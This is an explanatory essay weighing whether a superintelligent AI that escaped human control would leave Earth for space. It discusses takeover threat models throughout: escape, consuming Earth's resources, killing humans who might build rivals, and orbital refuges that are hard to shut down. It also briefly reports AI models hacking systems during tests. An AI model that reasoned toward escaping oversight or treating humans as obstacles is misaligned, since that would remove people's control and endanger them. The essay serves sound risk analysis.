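# Would AI leave Earth alone? Speculative scenarios and estimates of existential risk

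## What is the argument that AI might leave Earth alone?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The main concern is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task. Estimates of the danger range from a fraction of one percent to near certainty, partly because people disagree about what such an AI would do once nobody could stop it. In the departure scenario, an AI escapes human control, goes to space because there is far more matter and energy there than on Earth, and leaves Earth and its people alone.

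People who find this plausible often conclude that extinction is less likely than the more alarmed researchers believe. They seldom spell out the steps. The argument needs something like these:

1. An AI escapes human control, and it is capable enough that humans cannot get control back.
2. Nearly all the matter and energy it could ever use lies outside Earth.
3. Getting at those resources is easier or safer for the AI than staying on Earth among people, so it goes.
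4. Its departure, and whatever it later builds in space, leave Earth fit for people to live on.
5. It has no strong enough reason to take Earth as well, or to get rid of humans before it leaves or afterwards.
6. A fair share of the AIs that might escape control would behave in this way.

So extinction is less likely than claimed.

The argument concedes a great deal at the start, because it assumes an AI that humans have permanently lost control of. Most of the list also describes just one possible future. The claim about how many of the possible AIs would behave this way is the part that concerns probability, and a person could accept all the rest while thinking that only one escaped AI in a thousand would leave Earth alone. The conclusion is also only about survival. People who stay on Earth while an AI takes the asteroids and the other planets are alive, but they have no say over what happens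 there, and perhaps not much over what happens to them.

### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduced his post. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning a superintelligence. He considers today's models low-risk but worries about later systems that improve themselves.

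Five days after the resignation, Oliver Kornetzke (2026) wrote in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* that he shared the fear then circulating, but he thinks people leap from a machine vastly smarter than us to one that exterminates us as if the steps in between were obvious. Even if the AI is autonomous, has goals that clash with ours, and has worked out that humans might shut it down, he argues, it would still have plenty of options short of killing everyone. It could bargain, deter, manipulate, make itself indispensable, or leave. He asks, "If Earth itself becomes the problem, why stay here?" Earth is a small store of matter and energy in a solar system full of asteroids, planets and moons, with hundreds of billions of stars beyond it, and as far as anyone knows, nobody lives anywhere else.

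This rests on an argument from consistency, which is the better part of the essay. People who expect extinction imagine an AI that invents its way out of containment, seizes infrastructure and defeats governments. Kornetzke thinks they cannot then assume, whenever it suits their conclusion, that the rest of its technology stays at a twenty-first-century level, since an AI that can beat every army can presumably build a rocket.

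That seems right as far as it goes, but it applies to his own side as well. He has the AI leave partly because fighting eight billion people would be an "unbounded risk", and an AI able to defeat every government is not running much of one. The abler the AI, the cheaper space becomes, and the cheaper Earth becomes too. The word he chooses for an AI with its own factories and spacecraft is "conceivable", which is a long way from a probability. (Departure is also only one of the harmless futures he has in mind. In others the AI preserves the biosphere for the information in it, or helps people to repair their governments and economies.)

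### The case for extinction, and where critics break it

The standard argument for existential risk from AI starts with the premise that AI will not stop at human ability. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, notes that the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating any human player in three days, and that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. An AI far beyond human ability will very likely pursue goals, and with today's understanding of training, those goals will very likely be misaligned, meaning that its developers did not intend them. More energy and material will help with nearly any goal, and so will avoiding shutdown. The thesis that agents with very different final goals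 share sub-goals such as these is called instrumental convergence. Humans live on some of that material and might try to shut the AI down, so the AI and humanity come into conflict over resources and control, and humanity loses.

In the autumn of 2026, critics challenged most steps of this argument. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, disputes the claim about capability, arguing that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, disputes the claim about goals. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten the species would be intelligent enough to value it, and that if he is wrong, people could fight back with other, friendlier AIs. He worries more about humans using AI to hurt one another.

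Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, argues in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that the killing itself is the weakest part of extinction scenarios. He complains that they contain tens of thousands of words on the computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on how humanity dies. He thinks these writers treat the physical world as a chessboard, where the cleverer player always finds some way to win, and forget how long it takes to haul the material for a machine civilisation around the globe.

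Someone can rely on the departure scenario without raising any of these objections. They can accept that AI will be powerful, have the wrong goals and want resources. The scenario even depends on the AI wanting resources, because that is why it goes to the asteroids. They deny only that this brings the AI into conflict with people. The scenario is therefore a survival story, an account in which humanity survives powerful AI because one premise of the argument for doom is false.

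The idea appeared well before Kornetzke's essay. In 2023 Ryan Sean Adams, a host of the podcast Bankless, asked MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky why an AI couldn't "just blast off of the Earth and go somewhere more interesting". According to the *Transcript* of the session, Yudkowsky replied, "It could if it wanted to." But he argued that an AI would start colonising the universe slightly sooner if it used up the readily accessible energy on Earth's surface before leaving, and that this would be reason enough to do so if nothing in its goals weighed against it.

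Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares have since given a fuller reply in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book on superintelligence. They argue that an AI could take Earth's resources as well as those in the rest of space. They compare this to how humans treat chimpanzees. Humans have plenty of territory and many are fond of chimpanzees, but they keep destroying chimpanzee habitat because they want land and wood and can take more without giving up what they have. Even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems' worth of material would not necessarily be safe, because it would start on Earth, and the most direct way to get that material may begin with digging up the planet.

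In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI indifferent to people would have reason to use the biosphere for energy if it yields more than it takes to collect, even though the Sun offers more. He adds a second motive for killing people: those who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about this, the size of space supports the argument much less than it seems to. Kornetzke's point about asteroids explains why an AI would go into space, but not why it would spare Earth. The AI would spare Earth only if it would lose more than it gained by taking it, or if something in its goals held it back. The comparison with chimpanzees is inconclusive, because they are endangered but still here, and some of the humans who want their land also want them to live.

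### Imagined goals

Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, objects that people imagine AI rising against humanity because they attribute to it human emotions and drives, which machines do not have. The objection has some merit, but it also applies to the harmless AIs that people imagine. Kornetzke's AI may treasure the biosphere as a scholar treasures a library, Franzen's values humanity much as a decent person would, and an AI that would rather move away than fight has a human-like dislike of conflict. Nobody has observed an AI that has permanently escaped human control and can act freely, so any goal that people ascribe to one, deadly or harmless, is imagined.

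Two scenarios show how freely people can imagine what an AI would do. In Kaveh's retelling of *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 kills all humans by 2030 because they get in the way of its plan to cover the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Kornetzke imagines an AI about as powerful and equally out of control, but has it go to the asteroid belt. No one can run an experiment today to determine which scenario is right.

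OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a test in an isolated environment. Maxwell reports that Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own systems. These incidents are some reason to take loss of control, the first step in the scenario, seriously, but they are almost no evidence about whether an AI that had escaped permanently would have a use for Earth.

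MIRI's researchers think their argument doesn't depend on guessing an AI's particular goal. In *The problem* (2025), a version of their statement for the online forum LessWrong, they agree that predicting the specifics of a superintelligence's behaviour seems impossible today. But they argue that most of the goals it could have would be very bad for us, and that it is a fallacy to treat good and bad outcomes as equally likely just because we don't know the details. This is a counting argument, which infers the probability that an AI will have a harmful goal from the share of possible goals that are harmful. It avoids relying on a single scenario, but whoever makes it still has to decide which goals count as possible and how likely training is to produce each one. Because nobody has built such a machine, those decisions also depend partly on imagination.

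### Extinction, existential catastrophe and AI takeover

Hubinger's figure was for extinction in the literal sense, the death of all humans. Some studies instead count an outcome as extinction if the number of survivors falls below a threshold. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, forecasters and subject experts estimated existential risks and tried to change one another's minds. The tournament's threshold was 5,000 survivors, according to AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*.

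In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a tyranny that never ends, even if a great many people are alive under it. In 2023, a group of AI sceptics and a group of people worried about AI worked together to find out why they disagreed, an exercise known as an adversarial collaboration. They defined existential catastrophe more narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that lasts a million years.

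In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over the future against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. A takeover might kill everybody within a week, or it might leave eight billion people in their homes, fed and unharmed but unable to change anything the AI had decided.

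## Why might an advanced AI prefer space to Earth?

The case for going starts with how small a part of the Solar System Earth is. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so at Earth's distance its light is spread over a sphere with a radius of 149.6 million kilometres. Earth catches only what falls on a disc with a radius of 6,378 kilometres (both figures come from NASA's *Planetary Fact Sheet*). Its share of the Sun's output is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

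$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{6{,}378^2}{4 \times 149{,}600{,}000^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Nearly all the rest misses every planet and goes into interstellar space. Yudkowsky uses the same figure in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He is answering the "e/accs", people who want AI development to go faster. He says they often argue from the size of space, much as Kornetzke does.

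Earth holds only a small share of the solar system's material. It has about 0.22% of the mass of the eight planets, and the Sun has more than 700 times the mass of all the planets together. *On eating the sun*, a blog post of January 2025, calls the Sun "the most nutritious thing that's reasonably close", meaning that it is full of the mass and energy that computers need.

The figure for mass overstates the advantage of space, though. Jupiter and Saturn account for 92% of the planets' mass, but they are mostly hydrogen and helium and have very deep gravity wells. Earth has just over half the mass of the four rocky planets, and the whole asteroid belt has only about 3% of the Moon's mass. An AI that wants iron and silicon would find more of both on Earth than anywhere else in the inner Solar System.

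Smaller bodies are easier to leave. Based on NASA's escape velocities, launching one kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes about 63 megajoules, before counting air resistance and the inefficiency of rockets. It takes about 9 from Mercury and about 3 from the Moon. An AI that wanted to build large things in space would rather mine the Moon than lift the same metal from Earth.

An AI with modest energy needs would not have to go to space for sunlight, but one that kept growing would eventually have a strong need to. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper, puts the Sun's output at more than 100 trillion times humanity's electricity production. By that estimate, the sunlight that reaches Earth is some 45,000 times what humanity generates. An AI that started with all the world's electricity could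 double its consumption about fifteen times before it used up that sunlight, or fewer in practice because of clouds and imperfect panels. The rest of the Sun's output would allow another 31 doublings.

### An environment for machines

Solar panels and chips can work in space without the air, pressure, water and food that people need, all of which someone has to send up or recycle. In a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night around the Earth, a panel is in nearly continuous sunlight. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say it can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as one on the ground at middle latitudes. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, sunlight is almost seven times as strong as it is at Earth's.

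Radiation is the obvious worry for electronics, and the Google team tested it by firing a proton beam at one of the company's AI chips. Behind shielding equivalent to about a centimetre of aluminium, they expect a chip in orbit to receive about 150 rads a year. The memory, which was the most sensitive part, started to misbehave after 2,000 rads, or about thirteen years' worth. (Single particles can also flip bits. The team thought the error rate probably acceptable for running a model but said that its effect on training needs more study.)

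Space also has no people nearby to interfere. Even companies see this as an advantage. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) mentions opposition from environmental groups and permitting delays among the problems that a data centre in orbit avoids. Permits would not matter to an escaped AI, but distance would protect it from people who wanted to cut its power or bomb its buildings. The asteroid belt is probably far enough away for now, but low orbit is not, since several countries have already shot down satellites.

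### Schmidhuber's prediction

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose students and colleagues developed long short-term memory, an influential type of neural network, has made this case for at least a decade. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reported a 2016 talk in which he predicted "trillions of self-replicating robot factories" in the asteroid belt by 2050 and the colonisation of the galaxy a few million years later. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he told a summit in June 2017 that AIs would realise that "most of the resources are not in our thin film of biosphere", and he had by then shortened his estimate for the galaxy to a few hundred thousand years. Later that year, in *Falling Walls*, an essay for Scientific American, he called space "hostile to humans but friendly to appropriately designed robots". In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial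 Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) again said that AIs which set their own goals would go "to the place where most of the physical resources are".

He argues that the most capable AIs will be those free to choose their own goals, because an AI that only imitates people will never become as capable. He expects these AIs to want to build more and bigger AIs, which takes matter and energy, and nearly all of both is in space.

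It is doubtful that AIs will want more and bigger AIs, since an AI free to choose its own goals might choose something that needs very little. But Schmidhuber expects many AIs with partly conflicting goals, and with enough of them it may not matter what most of them want. The ones that expand will end up with nearly all the resources, even if they were rare at first. This is probably the best argument that *some* AI will go to space. It is much less reassuring about Earth, because the same competition rewards any AI that also uses Earth, and even one such AI would mean that Earth isn't left alone.

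Schmidhuber writes that some AIs will stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", but a superintelligence might understand it fully before long. He doesn't promise that people will keep control of anything. He expects them to play no significant role in the spread of intelligence through the cosmos, and he thinks that's fine.

His dates look far too early. Growing from one factory to a trillion takes forty doublings, so even if a self-replicating factory were at work in the asteroid belt today, the number of factories would have to double about every seven months to reach a trillion by 2050. No such factory exists, and he said himself in the 2024 talk that no AI-driven robot could do what a twelve-year-old boy can do with a football. These are reasons to doubt the timetable, but the argument about where the resources are would still hold if the expansion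 came centuries later.

Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, which he wrote with Anthropic's model Claude, reaches a similar conclusion from ecology. He begins with a 1934 experiment in which the biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium* in one flask with the same food, and one died out. Bardi thinks that humans and AIs now compete for land, but that AIs will find better energy in space and may leave most of the Earth to people, with something like a treeline between them. But grass survives above a treeline because trees can't grow there, and machines can work well on Earth. The boundary would keep people safe only if AIs couldn't cross it or didn't want to.

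### Smith's proposal to develop space early

In *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2025) compares people trying to predict a superintelligence to ants five million years ago guessing what humans would do to their anthills. He accepts that such an AI might kill everyone, but he isn't very afraid of it and would rather find ways to lower the risk than give up the technology.

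Noah Smith asks why an AI that could use all the world's water, energy, land and minerals would let people have any. One of his answers is to let the AI change its own desires until it wants less. In the passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, he also wants to "minimize the degree to which humans and AIs are in actual, real competition". He suggests doing this by speeding up the development of space, which is much less hostile to computers than to people.

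Smith's policy doesn't require anyone to know what the AI wants. Suppose the AI has a limited number of machines and puts each one where it will produce the most. If there are already cheap rockets, mines on the Moon and power stations in orbit, more of its machines will go to space and fewer will compete with people for land. This works as long as machines are scarce. An AI whose factories build more factories will eventually have enough machines for both Earth and space, and then cheap access to space will no longer protect farmland. The policy might therefore postpone the competition, perhaps for a long time, without ending it.

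Computers in orbit would also be harder to shut down, because people couldn't simply unplug them. If people build an industrial base in space and then lose control of an AI, the AI may gain a refuge that it would otherwise have had to build from Earth, where people might notice and interfere.

People have started on something like this policy for commercial reasons. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX to deploy up to a million data centres in low orbit, as David (2026), in *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation*, reports. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX says its goal would need thousands of launches a year, while regulators have approved or cleared about 145 a year for Starship, its largest rocket, which has reached orbit only twice. (Canales used to work for Viasat, a rival of SpaceX.)

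### Reasons to stay at first

Research on these data centres gives some idea of what launch would cost an AI that left today. Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, put the current price at roughly $1,500 per kilogram. They calculate that solar power in orbit would match the cost of off-grid power on Earth if launch fell to about $250 per kilogram, and would be cheaper than every source of energy on Earth at about $50. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think $200 is possible by about 2035 if prices keep falling by a fifth each time the total mass launched doubles. That would take about 180 Starship launches a year.

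Turyshev (2026) is less hopeful in *Orbital Data Centers*. He allows $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for both launching and building the spacecraft, but a Falcon 9 launch alone currently costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that. Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, reports a later analysis by Turyshev in which orbit remains 19–29% more expensive than Earth even at $100 per kilogram. The estimates differ partly because Parrack and Moorhouse use the cost of off-grid power for comparison, while Turyshev's later figure assumes current electricity prices.

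These prices are all for launching finished hardware from Earth. Tomaswick thinks that if people could manufacture data centres in space, the answer would be "an obvious yes". An AI would have to pay to launch its first factories and anything they couldn't make, but after that the cost per kilogram of launching from Earth would matter less and less.

Cooling is less of an obstacle than it sounds. A vacuum carries no heat away, so a computer in space has to radiate it, and the power that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature:

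$$P = A\sigma T^4$$

Here $A$ is the radiator's area and $\sigma$ is a physical constant. Van Berkel (2026) calculates in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* that a satellite using 40 kilowatts needs about 38 square metres of radiating surface at 370 kelvin (97 °C). Turyshev's more detailed design for a megawatt of computing has 2,500 square metres of radiators and 5,640 square metres of solar panels, so the panels take up more than twice the area of the radiators. Chips that could run at a 20% higher absolute temperature would halve the radiator area, and an AI that designed its own chips might be able to make them.

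Signal delay is harder to get around. Training a large model means splitting the work between hundreds of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Van Berkel finds that links between satellites are too limited for training in orbit to compete with a data centre on the ground, though running a finished model there may be feasible. Delays between planets are much longer. A radio signal takes about 4 to 21 minutes to reach Mars, and *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) counts delay from distance among the limits that better operations are unlikely to remove. An AI spread from Earth to the asteroids could not work as a single fast mind. It would have to let its outposts make most decisions alone, which it might not trust them to do.

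An advanced AI's strongest reason to stay on Earth is that the factories are here. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, debate when AI systems could, without human help, run and expand the mines, power plants and chip factories they depend on. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives a median of fifty years and less than a 10% chance in the next twenty. He points out that robots are far less durable and far harder to repair than people, and that much of what chip workers know is not in any textbook. Cotra replies that AIs could learn it by training on the job or by trial and error, and that they might use tiny machines based partly on biology instead of clumsy robots.

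Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found this dependence reassuring in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), because an AI that needs people to mine its metals and build its data centres has good reason to keep them alive. But they conceded that if all of that work were automated, a superintelligence might decide that people were superfluous. An AI that was ready to move to the asteroid belt would no longer need people, because if it could mine and make chips there without help, it could surely do so on Earth.

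An AI could also expand into space without leaving Earth. Schmidhuber expects AIs to travel by radio, from transmitters to receivers, and a program sent this way can keep running where it started. Space has most of the sunlight and matter, which is a good reason to send a copy there, but that gives the copy on Earth no reason to stop building.

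## Would expansion into space leave Earth habitable?

The main objection to the departure scenario, raised by Yudkowsky and Soares, is that an AI could go to space and use up Earth as well. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call the scenarios in which people survive "niche" and write that the most likely outcome is an AI that consumes the Earth for resources. Soares was slightly milder on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, saying that if AIs care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

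Early in its expansion, an AI might take resources that people need to survive. It might also overheat the planet, block the Sun, or deliberately kill people because they are dangerous to it.

### Using Earth to get started

An AI would have to begin its expansion on Earth, because the factories are here. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 adversarial collaboration in which a worried participant, under the pseudonym Xander, asked why a superintelligence would "leave humans in control of Earth's resources during its initial expansion", "when its resources are most bottlenecked". Xander thought such an AI could easily kill more than 90% of people, and that doing so would clearly suit it better than missing out on much of Earth's resources.

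The size of space is a weak reason to expect an AI to leave Earth alone. An AI can't use the asteroids until it reaches them, and in its first years a power station on Earth may be more useful to it than all of Jupiter.

It is less clear how much the AI would gain. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that an AI could burn the biosphere for energy, and estimates from memory that a square metre of it holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That seems about right for land. Living things contain some 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules, or about thirty years of humanity's present energy use. Early on, an AI might well want that energy. But it equals only about 33 hours of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so an AI with a large industry in space would have little use for it.

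Soares's reason for an AI to hurry is that the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies keep moving beyond the reach of any probe, so an AI that leaves sooner can reach more of them. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that probes launched from here at 99% of the speed of light could reach about four billion bright galaxies. By their figures, an AI that waited a year would lose a little less than one galaxy, and one that waited a month would lose about two parts in a hundred billion of everything it could have reached.

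Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, made much the same point in the comments under Soares's post. He guessed that keeping Earth fit for people would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year", and that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. That gain is so small that even a very slight preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh it, though an AI with no interest in people might still refuse to give it up.

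Haste matters much more if the AI has rivals. Christiano argues that a few days' lead gains nothing for AIs as a group but can get one of them a far larger share of resources, and he thinks this is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares replied that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, apparently because he thinks a single AI would soon gain a decisive advantage. The argument from timing is therefore strongest in a scenario that Soares himself considers unlikely.

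An AI that acted quickly could kill a great many people unintentionally. If it took over the power grid and the fuel supply to run its own factories, tractors would stop, fertiliser plants would close and cities would run out of food.

One reply is that an AI could take 99% of Earth's material and still leave enough for everyone. This is probably true of metal ores, but not of the planet as a whole or of its land. The remaining 1% of the planet would have less mass than the Moon, which is too small to hold an atmosphere. One percent of the land would give each person about 180 square metres, and farmers now use nearly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. People might live on so little if the AI built them artificial habitats, but it would then be looking after them, which goes well beyond leaving them alone.

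### Waste heat

Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a much more important danger than anything an AI might do to the Sun. Riley, another worried participant in the Rosenberg study, listed the side effects of large infrastructure projects among the reasons to expect that a badly misaligned AI would kill everybody. Heat is the easiest of these side effects to calculate, since nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, whatever they are making.

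The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth catches 4.5 parts in ten billion of that and reflects about 30% of what it catches, so it absorbs

$$3.8\times10^{26} \times 4.5\times10^{-10} \times 0.7 \approx 1.2\times10^{17}\ \text{watts}$$

or 120,000 terawatts. People use about 20 terawatts of energy in all its forms. Heat equal to a tenth of the absorbed sunlight would therefore be 12,000 terawatts, or 600 times present use.

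A planet's temperature settles where it radiates as much heat as it takes in. Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvin (−18 °C), which is called its effective temperature, and greenhouse gases keep the surface about 33 degrees warmer than that. Because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, 10% more heat would raise the effective temperature by

$$255 \times \left(1.1^{1/4} - 1\right) \approx 6\ \text{degrees}$$

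An industry that began at humanity's present energy use and doubled every year would get there in a little over nine years:

| Years of doubling | Energy use (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Rise in effective temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01° |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1% | 0.7° |
| 9 | 10,240 | 9% | 5° |
| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 10° |
| 12 | 81,920 | 68% | 35° |
| 14 | 327,680 | 273% | 99° |

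The surface would eventually warm by more than this, partly because warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas. Twelve thousand terawatts is about 24 watts for each square metre of the planet. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has the same effect as adding about 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists expect it to warm the surface by around 3 degrees. Scaling that up to 24 watts gives 18 degrees, although the scaling is unreliable for warming this large. The oceans would delay the warming, perhaps by decades, but they wouldn't prevent it.

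In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) found that if any technological species on a planet like Earth increases its energy use by about 1% a year, waste heat may make the planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years. At that rate, energy use would grow 600-fold in about 640 years.

Heat would become a problem in a decade rather than centuries if the economy doubled every year, but no large economy has ever grown that fast. People who expect such growth imagine robot factories building more and better robot factories, a process *The industrial explosion* describes. Pascal, a worried participant in the 2023 study, thought that if AI did cause an existential catastrophe, growth would probably pass 100% a year first. Anyone who finds such rapid growth implausible has much less reason to worry about heat in the near future, but slower growth would only delay the problem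 unless growth eventually stopped.

The calculation also assumes that the energy comes from fusion, fission or collectors in orbit that beam power down. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because most of that sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but they take up land. If panels produce an average of 45 watts per square metre, seven doublings would cover 38% of the land on Earth, which is more than all farms and pastures occupy today. An AI that relied on ground panels would therefore cause starvation before it made Earth too hot for people.

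The heat would harm machines too, but an AI that stopped for its own sake would probably stop too late for people. The satellite radiators described earlier work at 370 kelvin (97 °C), and in the table Earth's effective temperature doesn't reach that until after the fourteenth year, about five years after the planet becomes dangerous for people.

Yudkowsky and Soares go much further, ending their book's extinction scenario with the AI boiling the oceans to cool its machines. They write in *Resources for Part II* that the scenario "isn't a prediction", but in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* they call the ending their best guess at what is physically possible. They concede that the particular technologies are speculative, but think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would run close to the physical limits, whatever those turn out to be.

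Boiling the oceans is physically possible. It would take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, which the Sun emits in about ten seconds. But at 12,000 terawatts, which is enough to wreck the climate, it would take about ten thousand years, and an AI with vastly more power than that could presumably put most of its computers somewhere with more room to cool them. People would be dead long before the oceans boiled, so the case for extinction doesn't depend on that happening.

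The best reply to the heat argument is that an AI could move its heavy industry off Earth early. Heat from a factory on the Moon goes into space and does people no harm. Suppose the AI stops expanding its industry on Earth after six doublings, when the direct warming is still under one degree, and by then has a thousandth as much industry in space. The space industry would need ten doublings to catch up, which would take ten years if it doubled every year, but a month if it doubled every three days.

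Christiano's guess of a month therefore assumes either very fast growth or a large head start in space. He says the delay depends heavily on how fast AI takes off, and would be hours or days on the faster timetable he associates with MIRI. Fast growth makes the heat dangerous sooner, but it also shortens the delay needed to avoid it. Even if the AI waited ten years, it would lose fewer than ten galaxies out of four billion. Noah Smith's proposal to develop space early would also help, because an AI that inherited working factories on the Moon would have less left to build in space.

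### Blocking the Sun

An AI that kept growing in space would eventually have a use for most of the Sun's light. The usual design for collecting it is a Dyson swarm, a very large set of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Collectors inside Earth's orbit would shade the planet.

The most detailed scheme for building a Dyson swarm comes from "Eternity in Six Hours", by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who were then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They were interested in why nobody has seen any sign of aliens, and wanted to show that a civilisation not much more advanced than ours could spread to other galaxies. The six hours are the time a complete swarm would take to gather the energy to launch probes to those galaxies.

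One proposal is to take Mercury apart. It would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A tenth of the energy would launch material into space, where machines would turn half of it into solar collectors, and these would beam power back to Mercury to launch more. Each load would take five years to process. Half of Mercury would be enough to surround the Sun, at Mercury's distance, with mirrors as heavy as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of it removed in the last four years because the work speeds up as collectors are added.

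They describe their assumptions as conservative and say the details matter little as long as the feedback loop works. But heat, the subject of a critical blog post called *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, does seem to matter. Lifting the whole planet against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and by their assumptions Mercury would have to receive ten times that much energy, most of it in those four years. If nine-tenths of it ended up as heat on the planet, the surface would have to be hotter than 10,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The Sun's surface is about 5,800 kelvin. An AI could process the material elsewhere, build enormous radiators or let the rock carry heat away with it, but 31 years still looks optimistic.

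Blake, a sceptic in the 2023 study, was "extremely skeptical" that anyone would build a Dyson sphere by 2100. That doubt is reasonable and matters for forecasts that stop in 2100, but it matters much less to whether an expanding AI would leave Earth habitable in the end.

Earth would hardly get darker for most of the time it took to turn Mercury into solar collectors, because taking the planet apart would require at most about one percent of the Sun's output. Earth would then go dark over about five years, as the last and largest loads of material became collectors.

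Soares says that Earth would freeze if a swarm of solar collectors blocked its sunlight, but that depends on what the AI does with the energy. Computing turns the energy into waste heat, which the AI has to get rid of. If the swarm radiated this heat evenly in all directions, about as much power would reach Earth as before, but as infrared, so the planet might stay warm without sunlight. It would freeze if the AI sent the heat away from Earth or stored a large part of the energy.

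That would not save many people, because crops can't grow on infrared. If crops under lamps turn about 1% of the electricity into food, a person whose body runs on 100 watts needs 10 kilowatts of lighting. All the electricity generated today would feed fewer than 400 million people, and almost none of the indoor farms needed to do it exist.

The AI could leave a gap in the swarm so that sunlight still reaches Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky estimates that the AI would give up only the tiny share of sunlight that falls on Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and expects the AI to refuse, as Arnault would. He argues that if an AI doesn't care about anything that lives on Earth, the size of the Solar System gives it no reason to give up that sunlight.

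His figure covers only the light that lands on Earth. Because sunlight comes from the whole face of the Sun, a hole at Mercury's distance would need to be about 860,000 kilometres wide. It would let out about 14 millionths of the Sun's light, or about 30,000 times his figure. The hole would also have to follow Earth around the Sun. Collectors at that distance orbit in 88 days, so they would keep crossing the gap and would have to turn edge-on each time. It would take fewer resources to collect all the light and shine a beam of it at Earth.

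None of this would be difficult for an AI that could dismantle a planet, but the AI would have to do it deliberately and keep doing it for as long as the swarm existed. It could also dismantle Earth, which would require about a week of the Sun's energy output, compared with 80 minutes for Mercury. Mercury is therefore the obvious place to start, but Earth's higher energy requirement would not protect it afterwards.

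### People as a threat

The second motive Soares gives for an AI to kill people is that they might build a rival AI, which doesn't depend on a need for resources. He thinks killing them would be easier for the AI than setting up monitoring that reliably catches everyone who tries.

The risk that a rival AI will emerge on Earth is a serious problem for the departure scenario, even if nobody dies. An AI that left Earth alone would leave behind data centres, chip factories and the people who know how to use them, and it might come back in fifty years to find a rival. A careful AI would at least leave guards, so people would be alive but permanently supervised rather than left alone.

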